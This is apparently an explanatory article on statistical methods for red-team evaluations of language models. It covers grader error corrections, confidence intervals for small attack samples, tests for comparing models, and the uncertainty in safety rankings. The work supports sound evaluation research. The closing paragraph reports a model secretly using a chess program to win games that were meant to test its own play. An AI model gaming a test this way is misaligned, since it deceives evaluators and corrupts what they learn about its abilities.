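The subtraction removes the score that the model would get if every attack failed. The division then rescales the remainder so that the model would score 100% if every attack succeeded. For model A, the corrected rate is $(0.22-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$, or 20%. For model C, it is $(0.15-0.05)/(0.55-0.05)$, also 20%, so the correction removes the false gap between the two models.

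The result depends on using the right error rates for each model. If the tester measures them on A and uses them for both, C's corrected rate becomes $0.10/0.85$, or 11.8%. The gap is then 8.2 points, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected gap of seven points.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, in which both people and the grader have labelled each answer. This adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

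$$\frac{\dfrac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of graded attacks, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. With 100 attacks per model and 50 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 5.8 points for A and 9.1 for C. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 21 points either way. The uncorrected difference has a margin of about 11 points, but around the wrong value. C's rate is less certain than A's mainly because its $J$ is only 0.5, so the division doubles every error in the numerator.

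Collecting the labels also takes a lot of reading. If only a fifth of attacks succeed, people have to read about 250 answers from each model to find 50 harmful ones. The tester could instead ignore the grader and have people label the test's 100 answers from each model. The margin of error on the difference between the models' success rates would then be about 11 percentage points, with no grader bias.

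Lee and colleagues worked out how good a grader must be before it is worth using in this way, assuming that it can mark an unlimited number of answers at no cost. A grader that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time when half of the attacks succeed, and their formula raises this to about 89% when a fifth succeed. By the same test, the grader in the example would be worth using on model A but not on model C. They also compared seven recent graders with people's preferences between chatbot answers. None was good enough, although one met the standard on an easier set.

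### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or the false positive rate. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's score on a large set of answers and subtracts the grader's average error on a small random sample that people have labelled:

$$\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \mathrm{ASR} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat Y_j$ is the grader's verdict on labelled answer $j$ and $Y_j$ is the human label, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In a typical sample of 100 answers from model C, people would find 20 successes and the grader would find 15, so the correction adds five points to the grader's 15% and gives 20%. For model A, the grader would find 22 successes where people would find 20, so the correction subtracts two points and again gives 20%.

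A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the grader:

$$\hat\alpha_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unlabelled}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{labelled}})$$

If the grader finds a higher success rate in the large set than in the labelled sample, the labelled sample probably contained unusually few successes, so PPI++ raises the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human labels. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. PPI++ also never divides by a small $J$, so it is much safer than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the grader is poor.

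Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any such method can be for yes-or-no labels. For models A and C, with 100 human labels per model, the approximate margins of error on the difference are:

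| Method | Other graded answers per model | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | none | 11 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 50 labels of each kind | 100 | 21 |
| Rogan-Gladen, 50 labels of each kind | 1,000 | 14 |
| PPI++, random labels | 100 | 10 |
| PPI++, random labels | 1,000 | 8 |

None of these would be enough to confirm a true gap of seven points. Adding even 1,000 graded answers to the human labels reduces the margin by only about a quarter, because the number of human labels still limits the precision.

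Ranking models takes still more labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested such methods on people's preferences between ordinary chatbot answers. The basic version ranked the models poorly. A version that first rescaled the grader's scores did much better, but with 400 labels it still identified the best model only 65% of the time.

### Reusing one model's calibration

Labels are the main expense, so a tester will want to calibrate the grader once and reuse the result for every model. Lee and colleagues defend a form of this reuse, arguing that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the calibration set and the test contain different shares of harmful answers, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly harmful. They consider this assumption realistic when the grader and its instructions stay the same.

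Prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage. If the tester used it with a calibration set in which half the answers were harmful, the corrected rates would be 24.5% for A and 35% for C. This would create a gap of more than ten points in the opposite direction, because the grader misses many of C's harmful answers and the calibration set contains far too many of them.

But a new model can differ in more than its share of harmful answers. In the example, the grader's sensitivity is 90% on A and 55% on C, which breaks the assumption behind reuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could cause such a difference. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers and correcting each group separately. This helps if the tester has identified the feature that misleads the grader.

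James Fiedler tested reuse across models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If a tester corrects C's score with A's error rates, the resulting bias is

$$\frac{\alpha_C(\mathrm{Se}_C-\mathrm{Se}_A)+(1-\alpha_C)(\mathrm{FPR}_C-\mathrm{FPR}_A)}{\mathrm{Se}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A}$$

This gives the 8.2 points by which C's rate was too low. Fiedler also shows that when two models share one calibration, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by $J$. Shared calibration can therefore make a gap larger, but it can't reverse one that has the wrong sign.

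Fiedler's data are exam questions, not red-team answers. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, so the answer key gave the truth. The graders saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. On 717 biology questions, Gemma was slightly better, by 4.8 points. The estimates with Mistral Large as the grader were:

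| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores put the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The grader recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Calibrating the grader separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide for the estimate to be useful. PPI++ put the models in the right order but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. On Gemma's answers the grader's $J$ was only 0.09, barely better than guessing, and no correction can extract much information from such a grader.

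The other results directly test the claim that a shared grader's errors cancel. Fiedler compared the same two models in four subjects, using two graders for each subject. In six of the eight comparisons, the true difference lay outside the 95% interval for the raw scores. In the other two, the errors nearly canceled, which Fiedler attributes to luck. In law, for example, Mistral Large overrated both models by similarly large amounts, so it got the difference right, but the other grader ranked the wrong model higher on the same questions.

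A check for unequal error rates can miss a problem too. In mathematics, the difference in $J$ between the two models was not statistically significant, yet shared calibration gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically equal. Comparing $J$ alone also misses cases like the example with scores of 0.60 and 0.46, where $J$ is 0.6 on both models, so the tester has to compare sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, as Fiedler's reporting advice allows. With 50 labelled failures per model, the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 10% will usually look like chance, although it can shift the gap between the models by four points or more.

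Lee and colleagues show what follows if the grader has the same error rates on every model, and Fiedler shows that it may not, so the two findings are compatible. The exam results are weak evidence of how large the problem is in red teaming, where graders can do much better than 0.09. But the human check of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed unequal errors in real attack results, so a tester needs evidence from each model before sharing a calibration across models.

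Error rates may also differ between harm categories. For models A, B and C, a separate calibration set of 100 labels for every model in every category would take 3,000 human labels. The whole test produced only 300 answers, so having people label all of them would be far less work.

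## What ten or twenty attacks per category can show

Suppose people label all 300 answers from models A, B and C, so grader error is no longer a concern. Each cell still contains only ten attacks. In the example category, three attacks succeeded against A and one against C, but ten attacks are too few to show much about the true success rate against either model.

### How far ten attacks can stray

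If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of successes $X$ in $n$ attacks follows the binomial distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If attacks on a model truly succeed 20% of the time, ten attacks produce exactly two successes only 30% of the time. They produce none 11% of the time, one 27%, three 20%, and four or more 12%. The measured rate in a cell can therefore easily fall anywhere from 0% to 40% for the same model.

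A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 3 successes in 10, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. Over many tests, at least 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate.

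For 1 success in 10, the exact interval is 0.3% to 45%, so the intervals for A and C mostly overlap. With twenty attacks, the intervals are only moderately narrower, at 12% to 54% for 6 successes and 1% to 32% for 2.

Even testing a full public list of requests leaves the success rate uncertain. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 requests, where the exact confidence interval is 41.7% to 58.3%. They add that the real uncertainty is probably much larger, because the target's sampling adds noise and real attackers will not send requests like those on the list. The interval also leaves out variation between runs.

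### No successes in ten

For 0 successes in 10 attacks, the exact interval is 0% to 31%. This is good evidence against a very high success rate, since a model that fails half the time would resist all ten attacks in only about one test in a thousand. But a model with a true rate of 10% would resist all ten 35% of the time, so zero successes don't show that the model is safe in that category. With no successes in twenty attacks, the upper end of the interval falls to 17%. Bringing it below 1% would take about 370 attacks without a success.

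When a test has many categories, one may also show no successful attacks by chance. If a model's true attack success rate is 20% in all ten categories and each category gets ten attacks, there is a 68% chance that at least one category will show no successes. A report that credited the model with stronger defenses in that category would be wrong.

### Why the usual interval fails

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, which takes the observed rate $\hat p$ and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

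$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for language-model tests, mostly using examples with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it breaks down on small tests. If no attack succeeds, $\hat p$ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if ten attacks had proved the model perfectly safe. With one success in ten, the interval includes negative rates.

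Bowyer and colleagues measured how often several kinds of interval contain the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval does much worse at low rates, which are common in red teaming. With ten attacks and a true rate of 5%, it contains the true rate only 40% of the time, because most such tests have no successes.

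Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate, which gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attacks, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For ten attacks, the four methods give:

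| Successes | Usual formula | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | 2% to 41% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |

The exact interval is the widest because it guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible true rate, and its coverage is usually higher. Wilson and Bayesian intervals are designed for 95% coverage on average and can fall slightly short for particular rates. Any of the three is reasonable, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty they all show.

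Bootstrapping, another popular method, doesn't help. It resamples the observed results many times and measures how much the success rate varies. If no attack succeeded, every resample has no successes either, so the interval again has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found bootstrap intervals too narrow on small tests. Arawjo (2026) found the same in simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items, reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

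Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate, but the software that accompanies the paper reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for a ten-attack cell. That may stop people from over-reading tiny samples, but a reader who sees "30%" with no interval may well take it at face value. Reporting an interval of 7% to 65% would warn the reader more clearly.

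### Comparing two cells

To compare A and C, the tester needs to know how easily chance could produce a gap like 3 successes against 1. Fisher's exact test calculates this by holding the total fixed at four successes in 20 attacks, ten per model. If the models are equally vulnerable, those four successes are equally likely to fall on any of the 20 attacks. A split at least as uneven as 3 to 1 would then occur 58% of the time, so the $p$-value is 0.58. Even a 4 to 0 split would give a $p$-value of 0.09.

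If one model has no successes in ten attacks, the other needs at least five for the $p$-value to fall below the conventional 0.05. If one has a single success, the other needs at least seven. With twenty attacks per cell, 6 successes against 2 still gives a $p$-value of 0.24, although 5 against 0 is again enough to fall below 0.05.

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant under Fisher's test, so comparing them by eye does not replace the test. For example, the exact intervals for 0 in 10 and 5 in 10 overlap between 19% and 31%, but the test gives a $p$-value of 0.03.

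Fisher's test is cautious with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian comparison. For 3 against 1, that comparison puts A's rate between 16 points below C's and 49 points above it, with an 84% probability that A's true rate is higher. This is some evidence that A's rate is higher, but it assumes that all rates were equally likely beforehand and that the attacks are independent and correctly graded.

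If both models received the same attacks, the tester can use a paired test, which ignores attacks that had the same outcome on both models. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts half the probability of the observed result and is therefore less cautious than the exact version. In the earlier example of 100 shared attacks, ten succeeded only against A and three only against C. The mid-p value is 0.057, whereas a test that ignored the pairing would give more than 0.2. The Bonett-Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired rates, runs from −0.5 to 14.2 percentage points for the difference between the models.

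Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired data instead. Arawjo compared it with the Bonett-Price interval in simulations and found that the interval performed better in the worst cases and was much faster to calculate. Neither method makes up for having so few attacks in a single category. To reach significance, the mid-p test needs at least five attacks that succeed against only one of the models, all against the same one, and the example category has only four successes in total.

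Chance alone can also produce large gaps between two models' scores. If both models have a true rate of 20%, their scores will differ by at least 20 points in 39% of categories with ten attacks each, and by at least 30 points in 16%. With twenty attacks per category, they will still differ by at least 20 points in 16% of categories.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

A test's power is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose the true rates in the category are 30% for A and 10% for C. Fisher's test would detect this difference only 6% of the time with ten attacks per model and 24% with twenty. Most such tests would miss the difference, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the models are equally safe.

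With ten attacks per model, the measured gap must be at least 50 points to reach significance, so the few tests that did detect the true gap of 20 points would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.5.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions needed. If the models face separate attacks with one try each, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_C(1-p_C)\right]}{(p_A-p_C)^2}$$

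attacks per model, where 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5% and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For 30% against 10%, the answer is about 60 attacks per model, or about 70 with the more cautious Fisher test. Testing three models in ten categories at 60 attacks per cell would take 1,800 attacks.

The overall scores of A and C are closer together, so distinguishing them takes more attacks. For 22% against 15%, the formula gives about 480 attacks per model, nearly five times as many as the test contains. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Using the same attacks for both models can greatly reduce the number needed. If 13% of attacks succeed against only one of the two models, as in the paired example, about 200 shared attacks would be enough.

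Averaging several tries at each request also helps, but only up to a point. In Miller's hypothetical test of 198 questions, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, an unlimited number of answers would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

Testers should choose the gap used in these calculations before seeing the results, based on how large a difference would matter to someone choosing a model. A gap measured in a small test is mostly noise, and using it may lead them to plan a test that is far too small.

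### Searching for the worst category

Readers of a safety report look for the category with the highest attack success rate, which is also likely to be one that chance has inflated. Suppose that model A's true rate is 22% in all ten categories and that each category is tested with ten attacks. There is an 82% chance that at least one category will show four or more successes, and a 39% chance that at least one will show five or more. The report would then name a weakest category even though all ten are equally weak.

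Chance can also produce large gaps between models. If A, B and C all have a true rate of 20% and each faces ten attacks per category, the highest and lowest measured rates differ by 30 points or more in about a third of categories. Across ten categories, the probability of at least one such gap is 98%.

Statistical tests don't remove the problem unless the tester allows for the number of comparisons. Three models form three pairs, so ten categories give 30 comparisons. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 79%. With samples this small, Fisher's test has a false alarm rate below 1% when both true rates are 20%, which limits the overall chance to about 23%. The rate is this low because the test rarely detects any difference, including real ones.

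The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, each $p$-value has to be below 0.0017 instead of 0.05. A model with no successes in ten attacks would then differ significantly only from a model with eight or more.

For comparing several models on small tests, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a less strict method that uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible. If models A and B truly differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the other two pairs can be equal. With three models, the smallest $p$-value has to be below 0.05 divided by three, but if it is, the other two need only be below 0.05. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo also recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates how strongly the comparisons are correlated and corrects less when the correlation is stronger.

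Running a second test on the categories that stand out in the first is more productive than correcting the first test's results, because a correction can't add information that ten attacks did not provide. If the example category looks worst for A, the tester can run 60 new attacks per model in that category alone. The second test then involves one comparison for each pair of models, and it excludes the lucky or unlucky results that drew attention to the category.

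### Many attacks on few requests

The calculations so far assume that attacks are independent, but attacks that share a base request usually aren't. If a model refuses one rewording, it will probably refuse the next one too.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect. If a test uses $m$ attacks per base request, and the outcomes of two attacks on the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger than that of independent attacks by a factor of

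$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Suppose that model A's 100 attacks were ten variants of each of ten base requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for variants of the same request. The design effect would be 5.5, so the 100 attacks would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and the standard error of A's score would rise from 4.1 points to 9.7. If all ten attacks in a cell were variants of one request, they would be equivalent to fewer than two independent attacks. With the same correlation, the 674 attacks in the Llama Scout test, which came from 68 attack goals, would be equivalent to about 120 independent ones.

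The real correlation can be much higher or lower than 0.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two ordinary benchmarks. One consists of school mathematics problems made from templates, in which the names and numbers change but the reasoning stays the same. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems, each from a different template, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for ten variants of each of ten templates. With only ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time.

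The other benchmark consists of programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical system, the correlation between results on tasks from the same project was below 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects therefore still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Variants of one harmful request seem more like the mathematics templates than like tasks from one project, but the correlation will depend on how much the attacker model changes the request.

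Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect largely corrected them in Qiu's experiment. With a correlation estimated from separate pilot data, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the mathematics test. The correction worked less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries, equivalent to an any-of-$K$ rate. With ten templates, those intervals contained the true share only 76% of the time. A tester also can't reliably estimate the correlation from a test with very few base requests, and with one request per category there is no other request to compare it with, so the estimate has to come from earlier tests.

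If every run includes the same ten harm categories with ten attacks in each, differences between categories don't make the overall score vary from one run to the next. The only correlation that affects this variation is the one that remains between attacks within a category.

Even attacks with different base requests may be near-duplicates. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted test prompts into numerical representations of their meaning and found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark they examined, including several attack sets from the Garak scanner. They estimate that treating prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The estimate assumes that prompts in a cluster have exactly the same chance of success, so the overstatement may be smaller in practice.

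They then recalculated the attack success rates for two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, giving each cluster equal weight. For one type of attack, the simple rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With clusters found automatically, the rates were nearly equal, at 25% or 26% for Mamba and 24% for Pythia. With clusters labelled by people, Mamba's rate was 20% and Pythia's was slightly higher at 23%.

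Part of this change comes from defining the score differently. If a pattern appears in 50 prompts, the simple rate counts it 50 times and the corrected rate counts it once. Which rate is better depends on whether the pattern is common because attackers use it often or because the person who wrote the list found it easy to vary. But if a ten-point gap between two models can disappear under the corrected rate, the list contains too few distinct attacks to establish the gap.

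### Borrowing information from other categories

A tester who can't run more attacks can make better use of the existing ones through partial pooling, which moves each category's rate some of the way towards the model's average. This is a compromise between treating each category separately, which gives very noisy rates, and merging all categories, which gives a much steadier rate but hides any real differences between them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses partial pooling to decide when a test has collected enough data, and recommends it particularly where some items have far fewer results than others.

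In a common version, the true rates of a model's categories follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. If category $j$ has $s_j$ successes in $n_j$ attacks, its pooled estimate is

$$\hat p_j=\frac{s_j+a}{n_j+a+b}$$

This is the rate the tester would get after adding $a+b$ imaginary attacks, of which $a$ succeeded. Suppose the tester adds ten imaginary attacks that succeed at each model's average rate, 22% for A and 15% for C. In the example category, A's estimate moves from 30% to 26% and C's from 10% to 12.5%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 13.5. For A, a category with no successful attacks would rise from 0% to 11%, and one with six would fall from 60% to 41%, so the method also makes the worst category look less extreme.

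The model normally sets the amount of pooling from the data, pooling the cells strongly if they differ no more than chance would predict and very little if they differ much more. Ten imaginary attacks would be appropriate for A if its true category rates had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. But ten categories with ten attacks each are not enough to estimate that standard deviation well, so the result can depend heavily on the tester's starting assumptions.

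The method also assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect a higher rate in one category than in another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this assumption explicit by linking only the subdomains within a domain through a shared distribution and treating the domains as independent.

Safety training can easily break this assumption, because a developer may add a special filter for one category and neglect another. If a neglected category has a true failure rate of 80% and eight of ten attacks succeed, the example's pooling would lower the estimate to 51% and understate a serious weakness. A tester who knows about the filter can leave the filtered category out of the pool or pool only similar categories together.

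One safeguard is to fit the model with and without pooling and see which version better predicts results left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, compared independent and partially pooled models this way for five tasks and chose a pooled one. Reporting the raw counts next to the pooled rates also lets readers see how much of an estimate came from other categories.

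### What the ten requests stand for

All these methods treat the ten requests in a cell as a fair sample of their category, which can be badly wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues audited the political-activities category and found that only one of its ten requests would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. Junjie Chu's group had reported attack success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and described this as a failure of the models to respect an explicit ban.

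Many of the requests ask whether the model can do a task rather than telling it to do so. One was for a set of policy proposals for a candidate, and Llama 3 replied only with a request for more details. Another was for campaign materials aimed at different demographic groups but didn't say that the campaign was political, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. A third was for persuasive telephone scripts. Llama 3 supplied a bland template, but the policy banned campaign materials only if they were tailored to particular groups. A grader that checks for willingness to help could count all three answers as successful attacks.

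Only one of the ten requests was a clear violation, and Llama 3 refused it. The exact 95% interval for how often the model answers clear violations is therefore 0% to 97.5%. An interval calculated from all ten requests would be much narrower, but it would estimate how often the model answers mostly borderline questions.

Before the test, people can check each request against a written definition of the category, which takes far less time than labelling the answers. In the example category, the three requests that succeeded against A might be ones that any model should answer. A's 30% success rate would then be a sign of helpfulness, and C's lower rate might mean only that C refuses too much.

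## When results support a ranking and when only a direction

A test of models A, B and C can support claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a failure can occur, for example that A sometimes answers fraud requests. A directional claim is stronger, for example that A is probably more vulnerable than C with this test's base requests, attacker model, number of tries and definition of success. A ranking is stronger still, because it orders all three models.

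| Claim | Attacks | Grader | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| This failure can occur | One request that the model should clearly refuse | One answer that a person has confirmed | One success |
| A is probably more vulnerable than C in this test | Comparable requests and equal numbers of tries for A and C | Error rates similar enough on A and C that they can't explain the gap | Enough attacks to make the sign of the gap unlikely to be chance |
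| The models stand in this order | The same, for every pair of models | The same, for every pair of models | Enough attacks to separate every neighbouring pair at once |

The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a large-scale demonstration of the weakest claim. In a 2025 contest that the UK AI Security Institute hosted, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Every agent failed at least once in each category of forbidden behaviour. This finding is useful, but it can't rank the models because it is the same for all 22.

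### What 22, 18 and 15 successes can show

The hypothetical comparison found 22 successes in 100 attacks against model A, 18 against B and 15 against C. The 7-point gap between A and C has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 18 points, which includes zero.

A probability is more informative here than a verdict of "not significant". Suppose that the tester had no prior reason to favour any rate, and that the uncertainty about each model's true rate follows a bell curve centred on its score. Then

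$$\mathbb{P}(\alpha_A>\alpha_C)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_C}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)=\Phi(1.28)\approx 0.90$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. By the same calculation, A is more vulnerable than B with a probability of 76%, and B is more vulnerable than C with a probability of 72%.

The ranking A, B, C is right only if both of these last two statements are true. Multiplying their probabilities gives 55%, which is slightly too high because both depend on B's true rate. If that rate is well above B's score, B is more likely to be above C but also more likely to be above A. Allowing for this, the full order has about a 50% chance of being right. That is better than the 17% chance of a random guess among the six possible orders, but a published ranking would still be about as likely to be wrong as right.

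These figures leave out grader error and variation between runs. If each model's true rate also varies by 5 points between runs, as assumed earlier for illustration, the probability that A is more vulnerable than C falls from 90% to 78%, and the probability of the full order falls to 36%. A single run of 1,000 attacks per model with the same success rates would raise the probability of the full order only to about 41%, compared with about 95% if the true rates did not vary between runs.

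Pairing would strengthen the directional claim without a larger sample. In the earlier example, where A and C faced the same 100 attacks, the standard error of the gap was 3.5 points instead of 5.5. With that standard error, the probability that A is more vulnerable than C would be about 98%, again without accounting for grader error or between-run variation.

### Uncertainty in ranks

The same calculation gives the probability of each rank for each model:

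| Model | Most vulnerable | Middle | Least vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| B | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| C | 6% | 27% | 67% |

C is probably the safest model, but there is a one in three chance that another is safer. B's rank is the least certain, which is typical of models in the middle of a table because they have close neighbours on both sides.

Statisticians have studied this problem in league tables of schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, warned that most institutions' estimates are too uncertain for a fine ranking, although a comparison can identify some institutions at the extremes. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998) found that ranks of British fertility clinics were unreliable even where success rates differed substantially.

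A rank can be much less stable than the score behind it. If eight models have true rates within two points of each other, a two-point error in one model's score can move that model from the top of the group to the bottom. Sorting also makes chance differences look meaningful. If ten models all have a true rate of 20% and each faces 100 separate attacks, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 12 points on average, so the published table might run from 14% to 26%.

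A tester can put an interval around a model's rank by counting how many models are clearly safer and how many are clearly less safe. *Inference for Ranks* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal version of this method. It begins with intervals for the differences between models, wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true differences at once. If five of 20 models are clearly safer than a given model and eight are clearly less safe, that model's rank is between 6th and 12th. In the comparison of A, B and C, no difference is clear, so each model could rank anywhere from 1st to 3rd.

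### Errors of sign and magnitude

Even when a report gives only a direction and no ranking, the direction may be wrong. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. In a Type S error, the estimate has the wrong sign, for example showing A as more vulnerable than C when C is more vulnerable than A. In a Type M error, the estimate exaggerates the size of the effect. The risk of both depends on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error.

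For two models with a standard error of 5.5 points on the gap, the risks are:

| True gap (points) | Wrong sign in any test | Chance of a significant result | Wrong sign if significant | Average exaggeration if significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 5% | 30% | 13 times |
| 3 | 29% | 8% | 7% | 4.4 times |
| 7 | 10% | 25% | under 1% | 2.0 times |
| 15 | under 1% | 78% | under 1% | 1.1 times |

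If the true gap is 3 points, a tester who always names the model with the higher score as the weaker one will be wrong 29% of the time. Naming a model only when the result is significant reduces the error rate to 7%, but the gaps that reach significance will average about 13 points. If the true gap is 7 points, a significant result almost always has the right sign, but the measured gap is on average twice the true one. Directional claims are best suited to this case, because the test can identify the weaker model but will overstate how much weaker it is.

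A tester never knows the true gap, so Gelman and Carlin recommend taking a plausible value from outside the study, such as from earlier research. For a new version of a model, the usual difference between versions would be a sensible starting point. If successive versions normally differ by 2 or 3 points, a sudden gap of 15 points in a test of 100 attacks probably overstates the true difference.

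### When more attacks make a wrong direction more certain

These risks come only from chance, and a larger sample reduces them. Unequal grader error can reverse the direction no matter how many attacks are run. Suppose C is the weaker model, with a true rate of 25% against 20% for A. As in the earlier example, the grader has a false positive rate of 5% on both models and a sensitivity of 90% on A but 55% on C. The expected scores are then 22% for A and 17.5% for C.

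With 100 attacks per model, this test would show A as the weaker model about 79% of the time, and with 10,000 almost every time.

A tester who calls a result "directional" is claiming that the grader's errors don't account for the whole gap, and has to support that claim with evidence. One way is to calculate how much the grader's error rates would have to differ between the models to produce it. If A and C both had a true rate of about 20%, a measured gap of 7 points would require a false positive rate about 9 points higher on A, or a sensitivity about 35 points higher. Either is possible. In the human check of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the grader overstated one model's rate by 6.6 points more than the other's, nearly enough to produce a gap of 7 points. A gap of 40 points would require much larger differences in error rates, which even a small human check could probably rule out.

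### The case against ranking

The argument against publishing rankings has four premises: the samples are too small to tell apart models ranked next to each other, the order depends on how the test was set up, safety has no single scale, and readers will treat the order as more certain than it is.

Small samples are a problem when models perform similarly, but not when the gaps between them are large. Beyer and colleagues, who criticise small datasets at length, acknowledge that even a small dataset can show that a method works if the effect is large enough. They cite a study that needed only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model could reach very high success rates.

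*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives a more extreme example. OpenAI's Astra secretly used a chess program in 20 of 20 games when told that the test measured its ability to play chess. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra did so in 0 of 5 games. The exact 95% intervals, 83% to 100% and 0% to 52%, do not overlap.

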